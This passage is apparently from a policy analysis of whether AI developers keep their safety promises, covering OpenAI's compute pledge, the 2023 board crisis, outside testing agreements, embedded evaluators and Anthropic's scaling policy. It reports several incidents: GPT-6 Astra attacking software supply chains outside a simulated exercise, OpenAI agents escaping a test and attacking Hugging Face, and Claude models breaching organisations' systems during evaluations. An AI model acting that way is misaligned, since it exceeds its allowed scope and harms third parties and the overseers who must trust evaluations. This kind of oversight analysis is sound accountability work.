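| Quarterly budgets by team | Research budgets tightened together and recovered as new processors arrived | Superalignment's budget stayed flat while the fleet and other research budgets grew |
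| Processor usage | Almost no idle capacity, and urgent work on the rest | Idle processors or low-priority work while managers refused requests |
| Notes on the 20 percent | Leaders set an amount and a schedule, then recorded that they could not meet it | Leaders declined to set an amount |

The log of flex requests would provide a hoop test for the scarcity explanation, which would fail if other research teams got extra compute when Superalignment did not. Managers might still have had a defensible reason, such as a better proposal from another team, but that would be a judgment about priorities.

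According to one of Kahn's sources, nobody gave the team a clear definition of the 20 percent, and Kwon did not give the senators one a year later. A shortage of processors can prevent a company from supplying them, but not from specifying how many it owes. The missing definition is therefore the best public evidence for the discretion explanation, although that evidence rests partly on a single unnamed source, and busy or careless leaders might also have left the promise undefined.

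Time should also help to separate the two explanations. The promise covers a fifth of the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it becomes easier to keep as the fleet grows. If the fleet reaches ten times its original size, the promised fifth will be only 2 percent of it. A company held back only by scarcity should be able to catch up before July 2027, and could prove it by publishing how much compute it promised and how much it has supplied.

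## Board control at OpenAI and other developers

Most of Kahn's sources said that the Superalignment team had more trouble getting compute after November 2023. OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman that month, but within five days he was back and most of the directors who had fired him were leaving. The buyback research predicts that a chief executive who has just defeated the board will deliver less of what the company promised. Power rarely shifts this abruptly between a board and a chief executive, so OpenAI is a good test of the prediction.

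### The firing of Sam Altman

A nonprofit controlled OpenAI, the company that made ChatGPT. According to Salib (2024), in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, its directors could hire and fire the chief executive. They could also declare that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people in every subject. That declaration would end the right of Microsoft and other partners to OpenAI's technology. Most directors had no financial stake in the company, and their main duty was to make AGI safe. According to Gold and Delouya (2026), in *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*, Sam Altman testified that he and his co-founders started OpenAI partly because they thought no one person should be in charge of AGI.

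The board had six members. Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, who chaired it, worked at OpenAI, while Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner were outsiders. On 17 November 2023, Sutskever and the three outsiders removed Altman. In a statement that gave no examples, they said he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (quoted in Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*).

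Several of the participants gave more detail under oath in 2026, in Musk's lawsuit. Fortune (2026) reported that Toner testified there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behavior involving Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight. Sutskever confirmed that he had written the board a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year, according to Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown*.

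Some of the complaints concerned safety. In a podcast interview in May 2024, Toner said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had repeatedly given it inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. Mint's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Come Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* reports that another former director, Shivon Zilis, testified that the board was extremely concerned that ChatGPT had been released without adequate communication to the directors. Zilis has children with Musk, so she was not a neutral witness. Murati said in a deposition that Altman had falsely told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. But Murati was an executive, so her account does not show that Altman misled the directors.

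At the trial, Altman mostly answered such accusations by asking to see the specific testimony or saying he was unaware of them. An outside review by the law firm WilmerHale gives him a better defense. The firm interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents, and OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings in March 2024. According to the summary, the review found that trust between Altman and the board had broken down and that the board was entitled to dismiss him, although his conduct did not require it. It also found that the directors had acted hastily, without hearing his side, and that they had not dismissed him over concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

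OpenAI did not publish the full findings, and WilmerHale reported to two directors who had joined in the deal that brought Altman back. Even so, the summary conflicts with Toner's account less than it seems to. She complained that the board could not rely on what Altman told it, not that an unsafe product had led to the firing. A board in that position can't oversee safety or much else. *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reports a decision that does not settle the matter either, because the case was about OpenAI's shift away from its nonprofit origins.

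### Why the dismissal did not last

The directors lost because the people and companies OpenAI depended on sided with Altman, not because a court overturned their decision. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and Altman returned. They could go to Microsoft, which had offered to hire Altman and Brockman and, according to the letter, would hire everyone else too. Microsoft had also committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied the computing power for its models. Employees also had money at stake, because the crisis endangered a planned sale of their shares.

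Sutskever signed the letter himself. He testified that he had changed sides to try to keep the company from being destroyed. The directors all faced this problem, because insisting on their decision meant risking the loss of almost all of OpenAI's staff.

Altman got only part of what he wanted. He agreed to the outside review and did not return to the board until March 2024, and D'Angelo kept his seat. But Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became its chair.

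### The 2025 restructuring

Altman's removal and return also started OpenAI's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would do charitable work in fields such as health care and education. The plan would have left the nonprofit with no more control than any minority shareholder, as Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) points out.

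The attorneys general of Delaware and California had the authority to object, because they supervise charities. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, a decision it said it had made after discussions with both offices. The restructuring went through on 28 October 2025. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) set out the conditions, including these:

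- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the company, OpenAI Group, and can remove them.
- On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission and not the financial interests of shareholders.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, can attend the company's board meetings but not serve as one of its directors.
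- Within a year, a second Foundation director must also be off the company's board.
- The company must report publicly on its progress toward its mission at least once a year (a California condition).

These promises are harder to abandon than most safety pledges because California can take a dispute to court and OpenAI's executives must be available to meet state officials every quarter. The last two conditions also have deadlines, so outsiders can check whether OpenAI has met them.

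The main weakness is that the two boards had almost the same members. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board, including Altman. If the Foundation considered removing the company's directors for neglecting safety, nearly everyone deciding would be judging themselves. Not For Private Gain, which had campaigned against the original proposal, notes that the Safety and Security Committee's powers are apparently set out in an unpublished document from September 2024.

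Shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but only up to a third of the board in any twelve months, which is two people on a board of seven. At the time of the restructuring, the Foundation held 26 percent of the stock, Microsoft about 27 percent, and employees and other investors the remaining 47 percent. If every share carries one vote, the other shareholders could remove a director without the Foundation's support only if about 90 percent of their votes were in favor (66.7 ÷ 74). The Foundation would then choose the replacement. These rules make a shareholder takeover of the board unlikely, though a director might still hesitate to delay a profitable model for fear of removal.

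OpenAI called the result "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen thought the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The board's failed attempt to assert itself in November 2023 hardly weakens his argument. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* argued that OpenAI had clearly been operating as a for-profit since at least that month.

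OpenAI has since added directors with very different backgrounds. In July 2026 it named two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, as it considered a stock market listing, according to *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026). In September Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher, joined the Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee. He wrote that he did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to acceptably reduce the risk of losing control of AI, as reported in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026).

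Christiano's appointment may satisfy Delaware's requirement but not California's. Delaware requires two Foundation directors who are not on the company's board, and Kolter and Christiano would be enough if Christiano stays off it. California's agreement requires "at least one current NFP director", besides Kolter, to serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" means someone who was already a director in October 2025, Christiano does not count. OpenAI says that a second director will "transition" to serving only the Foundation, which supports this stricter reading. Under that reading, one of the directors already serving in October 2025 would have had to leave the company's board by 28 October 2026.

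### The power index applied to OpenAI

The weights in the buyback study's index cannot be applied to another company, so the table shows the four facts underlying the index. It excludes Altman from the director count and starts his tenure in 2019, when he became chief executive. The 2026 figures are based on the directors listed in June, assuming none had left by September.

| | Just before the firing, November 2023 | November 2024 | September 2026 |
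|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's years as chief executive, against the other directors' average years on the board | 4.7 against 5 to 6 | 5.7 against 1.4 | 7.5 against 2.3 |
| Other directors who joined after he took over | 1 of 5 | 7 of 8 | 9 of 10 |
| Does he chair the board? | No | No | No |
| Directors' stock in the nonprofit | None exists | None exists | None exists |
| Usable items that point to a powerful chief executive | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

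By this count, Altman was weak in November 2023 and has been much stronger since. Under the coding rules for AI developers, his power also rose, from low to intermediate. It was low before the crisis because none of the three signs of a powerful chief executive clearly applied, and intermediate afterwards because he had won an open dispute with the board.

The item on directors' stock ownership does not work for a nonprofit. In the buyback study, directors with few shares had less reason to stand up to the chief executive, so a board with none would count as weak. But OpenAI wanted directors without a stake so that they would be free to put safety ahead of profit. This was the board's main safeguard, so the lack of shares should not be scored as a sign of CEO power.

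The item on new directors also needs care because it assumes that the chief executive had a large say in choosing them. Altman was not on the board when it picked the three directors who joined with him in March 2024. Christiano also raises Altman's score, although his views suggest that he was not chosen for deference.

The index's most serious failure is that it ranked Altman lowest just before he won his dispute with the board. It correctly reflected the board's power to dismiss him, but it could not show that the dismissal would fail. A shareholder-owned company of the 1980s could usually replace its chief executive without losing most of its staff, so there was little need for the index to measure staff loyalty. The index also leaves out who supplies the company's money and computers.

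### Compute refusals before and after the crisis

The Superalignment team existed for about four months under the old board and six months after the crisis. A single source told Kahn that the team had trouble getting compute from the start. If managers were already refusing requests in the summer or early fall of 2023, the change of board cannot explain those refusals, and the explanation fails its hoop test for that period.

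The later refusals came after the board changed, so that change could have been a cause. Leike's complaint about his last months at OpenAI is consistent with the five sources who said things got worse. But Sutskever, who sat on the board (Fortune, 2023) and co-led the team, stopped working at OpenAI during the same crisis, so the team lost its strongest advocate among both managers and directors at once. The dates alone cannot show which loss mattered, or whether growing demand for ChatGPT would have left the team short of resources anyway.

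Sutskever's seat on the board also makes the early refusals more surprising, because if they happened, one of the company's six directors was running the team at the time. None of the directors' complaints described above was about compute, and it is not publicly known whether the old board ever asked how much the team was getting. If a board never checks whether a promise is being kept, its independence from the chief executive may not help enforce that promise.

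One version of the CEO-power explanation fits the timing. Altman may have been just as powerful before November, because the staff and Microsoft would have backed him then too, and the crisis only revealed that power. Early refusals would then be unsurprising. But this kind of power was hard to see beforehand, and anyone who infers it from the outcome of the crisis can explain the refusals only in hindsight.

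### Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic tried to solve the problem of board control with its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees have no financial interest in the company and hold a special class of stock that lets them elect some of its directors. In September 2023, Anthropic said that the trustees would be able to elect a majority of the board within four years. By the time Anthropic went public, they elected four of the seven directors, so the company kept this promise. This promise required more of the founders than publishing a document would, because they gave up the right to choose most of the people who can dismiss them.

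Anthropic's trust is more separate from management than the OpenAI Foundation is, since Altman sits on the Foundation's board. But Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, and the founders held just over half the vote when the company listed. The trust also has not faced a crisis like OpenAI's in November 2023. Directors elected by the trust could vote to dismiss Dario Amodei and then find, as OpenAI's board did with Altman, that the staff preferred to leave with him.

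Mark Zuckerberg would almost certainly win a dispute with Meta's board. He founded the company, chairs the board and controls a majority of the shareholder vote, so directors who opposed him could lose their seats. Elon Musk had similar control of xAI, which he later merged with SpaceX, according to Arroyo (2026), in *OpenAI poaches another SpaceX sales lead for cybersecurity business*. Less is known about xAI's board before the merger.

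Google DeepMind is part of Google, so the relevant board is that of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, is not a founder and does not chair the board, and most of the directors joined before he became chief executive in 2019. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, are still directors and together hold most of the shareholder votes. Pichai therefore has less power over his board than the other chief executives discussed here.

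The table excludes stock from the index and pairs each company's score with one promise. Almost any founder scores high on two of the remaining items.

| Developer | Index items that point to a powerful chief executive | CEO power under the coding rules | One promise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0 of 3 before the crisis, 2 of 3 a year later | Low, then intermediate | A fifth of its compute for superintelligence alignment | Far short, on the most natural reading |
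| Anthropic | 2 of 2 known | Intermediate | A trust that elects most of the board | Kept |
| Meta | 3 of 3 | High | Publish a safety framework | Kept |
| xAI | 2 of 2 known | High | Share evaluation results | Not kept for Grok 4, which came without a model card |
| Google DeepMind | 0 of 3 | Low | Publish a safety framework | Kept |

The most useful comparison is between Meta and Google DeepMind, because they made the same promise at Seoul. Zuckerberg has as much power over his board as a chief executive can have and Pichai has much less, yet both companies published a framework. But the promise required little of them, so it is a weak test of what either would do when money was at stake. The other promises differ too much in what they required for the column of results to mean much. With only five companies, a relation would have to be nearly perfect to be distinguishable from chance, and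 the table shows nothing close to that.

### The board or the company's resources

On this evidence, CEO power over the board does not predict which developers keep their safety promises. The best evidence for a link is weak. OpenAI's safety team apparently fared worse after Altman prevailed, but it may already have been short of compute when the board still had strong formal powers, and it lost its main advocate at the same time as Altman prevailed. Anthropic's founders, meanwhile, kept a promise that reduced their own control. This fits with Westphal and Zajac, who expected less decoupling where powerful insiders wanted what outsiders were demanding.

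Control of staff, capital and compute explains the events of November 2023 much better than legal authority does. The directors had all the legal power they needed, but Altman had the support of the staff and of Microsoft, and OpenAI could not do without either. The claim that the same factors decided how much compute the safety team received needs further evidence. Investors and customers wanted products, which would have put pressure on any chief executive, including one who believed in the pledge.

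Some 700 employees could force the board to take Altman back because OpenAI could not have operated without them. The Superalignment team had about 25 people, or 3 percent of the workforce at the time of the crisis. When its two leaders left the following May, Leike in protest over safety, OpenAI disbanded the team and kept operating. Employees may be able to make a company keep a safety promise, but probably only if the staff it needs most are willing to leave over it.

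## Agreements to let outsiders test models

Outside testers have much less leverage over a developer than its staff do, but they can publish what they find. Since 2023, developers have promised to let governments and independent researchers examine their models. Press reports from 2024 suggest that most developers did not do so at first. By December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had given a British government institute early access to several important models, and both had agreed to let outside researchers work inside the company. But nearly all of these testers study how a model behaves, and few check whether the company keeps its promises.

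### The Bletchley understanding

Two accounts differ on what the companies agreed to at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Rishi Sunak (2023) announced "a landmark agreement" between governments and companies to test new models together before release. He also welcomed the companies' agreement to deepen Britain's access to their models. A new UK AI Safety Institute, later renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI), would do the testing.

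In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), nine companies (counting Google DeepMind as part of Google) joined ten countries and the European Union in recognizing "the importance" of working together on tests. They agreed that someone should assess the risks of new models before and after deployment. The text does not specify how many models the companies would share or how much access and time testers would get. No company promised to delay a release until the testers had finished.

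The text also made each government responsible for ensuring that outsiders evaluated the models "developed within their countries". That gave Britain a good claim to test models from Google DeepMind, which is based in London, but a weaker claim to test models from California.

In 2024 Politico found that only Google DeepMind had given AISI access to models before release, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not, according to a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful model available to the public, without giving AISI time to test it. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, called testing before deployment "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Meta's spokesperson argued that an American company should only have to follow American rules. Other people at the companies worried that testing could leak trade secrets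 or slow down releases.

One company in four had delivered on Sunak's version of the agreement, but the published text is too vague to score companies against. When a reader doubted that the companies had promised anything specific, the newsletter conceded that they had not broken a written commitment. It still held that they had probably made an informal promise and violated its spirit, since none of them denied making one when reporters asked. That seems a fair reading, but this is a poor example of decoupling because nobody can say exactly what was promised.

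The government's limited capacity may also have contributed to the failure. AISI was only months old, and its first task was to build a process for evaluating models. But if it could test Google DeepMind's models, inexperience can't fully explain why it didn't test any other developer's.

### American agreements and the Gemini dispute

Clearer promises followed in August 2024, when the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive access to each company's major new models before and after their public release. Jackson's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024) notes that the agreements were not legally binding. Later that year, the American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's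 o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release and published the results afterward.

Google DeepMind, the only company to have given AISI early access in Politico's account, was the next to face criticism, after it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without details of its safety testing. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed a letter from the campaign group PauseAI UK that said the release set "a dangerous precedent". According to *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge*, a summary of a *Time* article, AISI did not have access before the release. A Google DeepMind spokesperson said the company did share the model with AISI, so it must have done so after the release.

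The wording "before and after" lets a company claim partial credit for giving access only after release, so Google could say that it had given the government access, while its critics could say that it had broken its word. Testing after release can still find flaws that the company then fixes, but it cannot inform the decision to release the model.

In September 2025, Hersey's *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* described OpenAI and Anthropic as building closer relationships with testing bodies, while campaigners worried about Google DeepMind. In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements with the American institute, by then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the institute had also renegotiated its agreements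 with OpenAI and Anthropic. All five companies' agreements were voluntary.

The Trump administration was also considering an executive order on reviewing models before release, according to Axios. *Three Calls Killed America's Latest AI Safety Order*, an essay in an online newsletter, claims that the White House invited chief executives to a signing ceremony that month and canceled it the next morning after last-minute objections. The order would have set up a voluntary review of up to 90 days. Axios' report makes it plausible that an order was being prepared but does not confirm the cancellation, and the essay alone is weak evidence that it happened.

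### British tests in 2026

AISI published results from several tests of new models in 2026. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, and *That Mythos moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, says that AISI had early access to it. AISI had been giving models the same hacking exercises since 2023, so it could compare Mythos Preview with older models. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found the largest improvement on simulated attacks that take many steps. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that a newer version of Mythos later completed all of AISI's attack simulations.

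The test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was more embarrassing for the developer. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes giving the model a simulated hacking exercise. AISI turned off the filters that normally block such activity to see what the model would attempt. In 29.2 percent of runs, Astra carried out a supply-chain attack on targets outside the exercise, which means it planted malicious code in software that other people install. The figure was 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI considers the main limitation of the result to be that Astra may have realized the targets were simulated.

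In December AISI published the results of testing GPT-6.2 Astra on a simulated company network with no planted weaknesses (AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). AISI had spent five months building the network and expected no model released in 2026 to break into it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model succeeded in all 12 attempts. OpenAI said that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter safeguards (TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*).

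| Model | Government tester | Access before release | Conditions | Results published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 (2024) | UK | No, according to Politico | No time for testing before release | None from before release |
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 (2024) | US and UK | Yes | Joint tests | After release |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | UK | No | Access after release only | None from before release |
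| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | UK | Early access | Hacking exercises and simulated attacks | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | UK | Yes | Cyber filters off, everything simulated | 25 days after the rollout began |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (2026) | UK | Yes | Cyber safeguards off | About two weeks after release |

Five of the seven models in the table went to a government tester early. This is not an implementation rate, because published tests are easy to find, while refusals usually come to light only when a reporter or campaigner pursues them. Calculating that rate would require a list of every major model the companies released and the date each tester received it. Public accounts also rarely mention how many days the testers had.

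The results for both Astra models came out after customers had started using them. Knowing that the public would eventually read about Astra's behavior may have given OpenAI a reason to strengthen its safeguards, but AISI had no power to stop the release.

Developers can also decide to interrupt outside testing. Anthropic halted its external cyber evaluations on 23 July 2026, apparently for several weeks. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic disclosed later that month that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations during evaluations, after a mistake left an outside company's testing environment connected to the internet. The halt was a sensible precaution and broke no known promise.

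### Evaluators inside the company

A test shortly before release can also come too late. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own) escaped from an internal test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behavior, wants evaluators to work inside developers with the same access as employees. Apollo has an interest in the idea because it hopes to do this work, but its argument about timing is sound.

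On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to such a program. Sam Altman then promised that OpenAI would do the same and give the evaluators "employee-like access". On 29 September both companies, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is also voluntary. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the signatories pledged to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators". OpenAI, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, said they agreed to independent assessments of their safety controls. Neither description includes a minimum level of access, so a company could satisfy the accord without giving evaluators the access Altman promised.

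Anthropic moved first, announcing on 15 October that it had begun giving employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic could require narrow redactions but could not veto METR's findings. Its other evaluators had much less freedom. SecureBio, which was reviewing Anthropic's claims about biological and chemical weapons, needed permission to publish.

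On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR would look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards). Apollo Research would investigate whether models try to subvert the people who control them. Transluce, a nonprofit, would examine the quality of OpenAI's own tests, and the company Goodfire would study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

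The terms that METR has at Anthropic and those that two of the evaluators have at OpenAI differ considerably:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Under way since October 2026 | Four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and their records |
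| Limits on publication | Narrow redactions | Redactions of confidential information, and limits on using what employees say | Redactions, and no results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| May explain the limits publicly | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Transluce wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. Apollo Research's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance.

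OpenAI replied that the industry had no standards for this kind of work yet, that evaluators could ask to speak to other employees, and that it expected to deepen the relationships. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027, but by December 2026 OpenAI had not delivered what Altman promised. Zvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the program but notes that OpenAI linked it to the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. This resembles OpenAI's reply to the senators about computing power, which also described a looser promise than the one the company had made.

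### Testing a model and checking a promise

AISI can establish how often Astra attacks the wrong target, but its test would not show whether OpenAI had followed its own safety policy before releasing the model. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, discuss how an outsider could find out. They distinguish several kinds of outside examination:

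- A model audit examines the AI system, for example by measuring how well it can hack.
- A compliance review examines whether the company is doing what its safety policy says.
- An adequacy review examines whether the policy, and the way the company applies it, would reduce the risk enough.

Only the compliance review directly measures decoupling.

Such a review also needs different evidence from a model test. Homewood and colleagues describe four sources, ranging from public documents and organization charts, through internal reports and staff interviews, to the company's code and monitoring systems. The simplest review they propose would use only the first source and end with a public acknowledgment that it took place. It would have missed the compute shortfall in OpenAI's Superalignment team. No test of ChatGPT would have revealed the shortfall either, but a reviewer with the quarterly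 compute budgets and a few interviews would have found it easily.

Homewood and colleagues think that reviews would probably increase compliance, partly because researchers in other fields have found that employees perform better when they expect an audit. They also warn that reviewers may leak secrets, employees may censor themselves, and an inaccurate review could create false confidence. One of the paper's contributors works at METR, which they name as a possible reviewer, though they also discuss accounting and law firms.

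By 2025, Anthropic and G42 had committed to compliance reviews. METR's published work at Anthropic has mostly checked the company's claims about risk rather than its compliance. In a 2025 pilot, METR used internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. For a later review, it read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of a risk report, and received answers to more than two dozen questions (METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*). These reviews are much closer to auditing a company than a hacking exercise is, but a company can estimate a risk accurately and still have broken a promise about how to manage it.

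METR's new access at Anthropic could support a compliance review, because METR may publish findings about the company's practices as well as its models. Zvi points out that none of the four projects at OpenAI checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments.

### Dependence on access

A tester whom the developer can shut out is in a weak position to criticize it. The developer does not need to threaten anyone. Evaluators know that they will want to test the next model, and a harsh report might cost them the chance. A tester who cares only about its own influence would publish a damaging finding if

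v > p × F

where v is the value of publishing it, p is the chance that the developer then refuses further access, and F is the value of that access. If future access is worth five times as much as the finding, a 20 percent chance of losing it is enough to make silence as attractive as publication.

METR says it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, and Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its work there. This makes both less dependent on developers' fees, but a developer can still refuse them access to an unreleased model. *Reuters* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and that critics worried because the companies choose their own reviewers.

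Dependence can also affect the choice of tests. Evaluators told the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, that current methods suit companies better than regulators or the public (*Safety first?*). METR's early work had a similar limitation. Before METR became a separate organization, its team tested GPT-4 but could not reliably judge the version that OpenAI launched, because they had not experimented on the final model or trained it further (*Clarifying METR's auditing role*).

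Even cooperative testers may have too little time. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let two METR employees and another researcher investigate on site for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Mother Jones is not a neutral critic, because its parent organization is suing OpenAI, but the researchers acknowledged this limitation of their analysis in their own report. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, similarly said of METR's team at Anthropic that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*.

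Institutional shareholders, who did not make companies deliver more in the buyback study, were weak monitors for a somewhat different reason. They had votes and legal rights, but there is little sign that they used them to check on companies. AI testers do check and publish unwelcome results, as AISI did with Astra, but they lack the right of access that the air-pollution inspectors in Short and Toffel's study had.

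### Habits that are costly to break

A less pessimistic view is that testing becomes harder to abandon the more often it happens. A developer that has shared its last four models with AISI will attract questions if it withholds the fifth. AISI has used the same exercises since 2023, so a missing model would also leave an obvious gap in the comparison. Staff on both sides learn how to arrange access safely, so each test takes less work than the last.

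Repeated testing lowers p in the formula, because excluding a familiar critic would embarrass the developer. It may also raise F, since an evaluator that has built its work around one developer has more to lose. Access therefore becomes more secure, but testers don't necessarily become more willing to criticize.

Anthropic's relationship with METR is the best example of a growing habit of outside testing, having gone from interviews and documents in 2025 to a team inside the company a year later. By contrast, Google DeepMind's early cooperation with AISI did not ensure access to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the resulting criticism came five months after the release, too late to affect it. A habit of giving outsiders access protects testing only if people notice quickly when the company breaks it.

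### Monitoring intensity

Testing pledges are easier to check than OpenAI's compute pledge because the tester always knows whether it received the model. By this standard, monitoring was low for the compute pledge and higher for access to GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI kept only its promise of access. This fits the prediction that closely checked promises are more likely to be kept. But lending a model to AISI requires far less of OpenAI than committing a fifth of its computing power, and that difference could explain the result just as well.

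The improvement since 2024 is also hard to attribute to monitoring. Reporters had exposed the early failures, but AISI had also gained experience, and models had become much better at hacking. Their hacking ability gave governments more reason to insist on tests and may have made developers want the government's opinion.

The September 2026 pledges allow a better comparison because Anthropic and OpenAI made almost the same promise within days of each other. Anthropic gave one evaluator something close to employee-like access within about a month. OpenAI had not done so by December, even though its evaluators published their terms and critics could see the shortfall at once. The public was monitoring both companies to a similar degree, so monitoring cannot explain the difference. Anthropic had proposed the idea and already worked closely with METR, while OpenAI was matching a rival's offer.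 Short and Toffel found that volunteers follow through more often than companies under threat, which may be relevant, although Altman faced competitive and public pressure rather than a regulator's threat.

These cases give the prediction only weak support. Being watched may make a developer keep an easy promise with a clear recipient, but it did not make OpenAI give outsiders an employee's view of the company. Better evidence should come from Transluce, which has said it will report what access it requested and which requests OpenAI approved or declined. An outsider could then calculate the implementation rate from the individual requests.

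## Successive versions of safety policies

Outsiders can hold a company only to the promises currently in force, and developers often rewrite them. Anthropic had said since 2023 that it would stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. On 24 February 2026, it dropped that promise in version 3.0 of its main safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Because Anthropic made the change openly, whether it counts as decoupling depends largely on how soon the company would have had to keep the promise.

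### The promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, required a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), if a model reached a certain level of capability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Anthropic's own summary at the time, quoted in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, was a little softer, saying that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work fell behind.

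Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set out the steps in more detail:

1. Anthropic tests a model against thresholds, such as the ability to help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. If it cannot show that the model is well below a threshold, it acts as though the model has crossed it.
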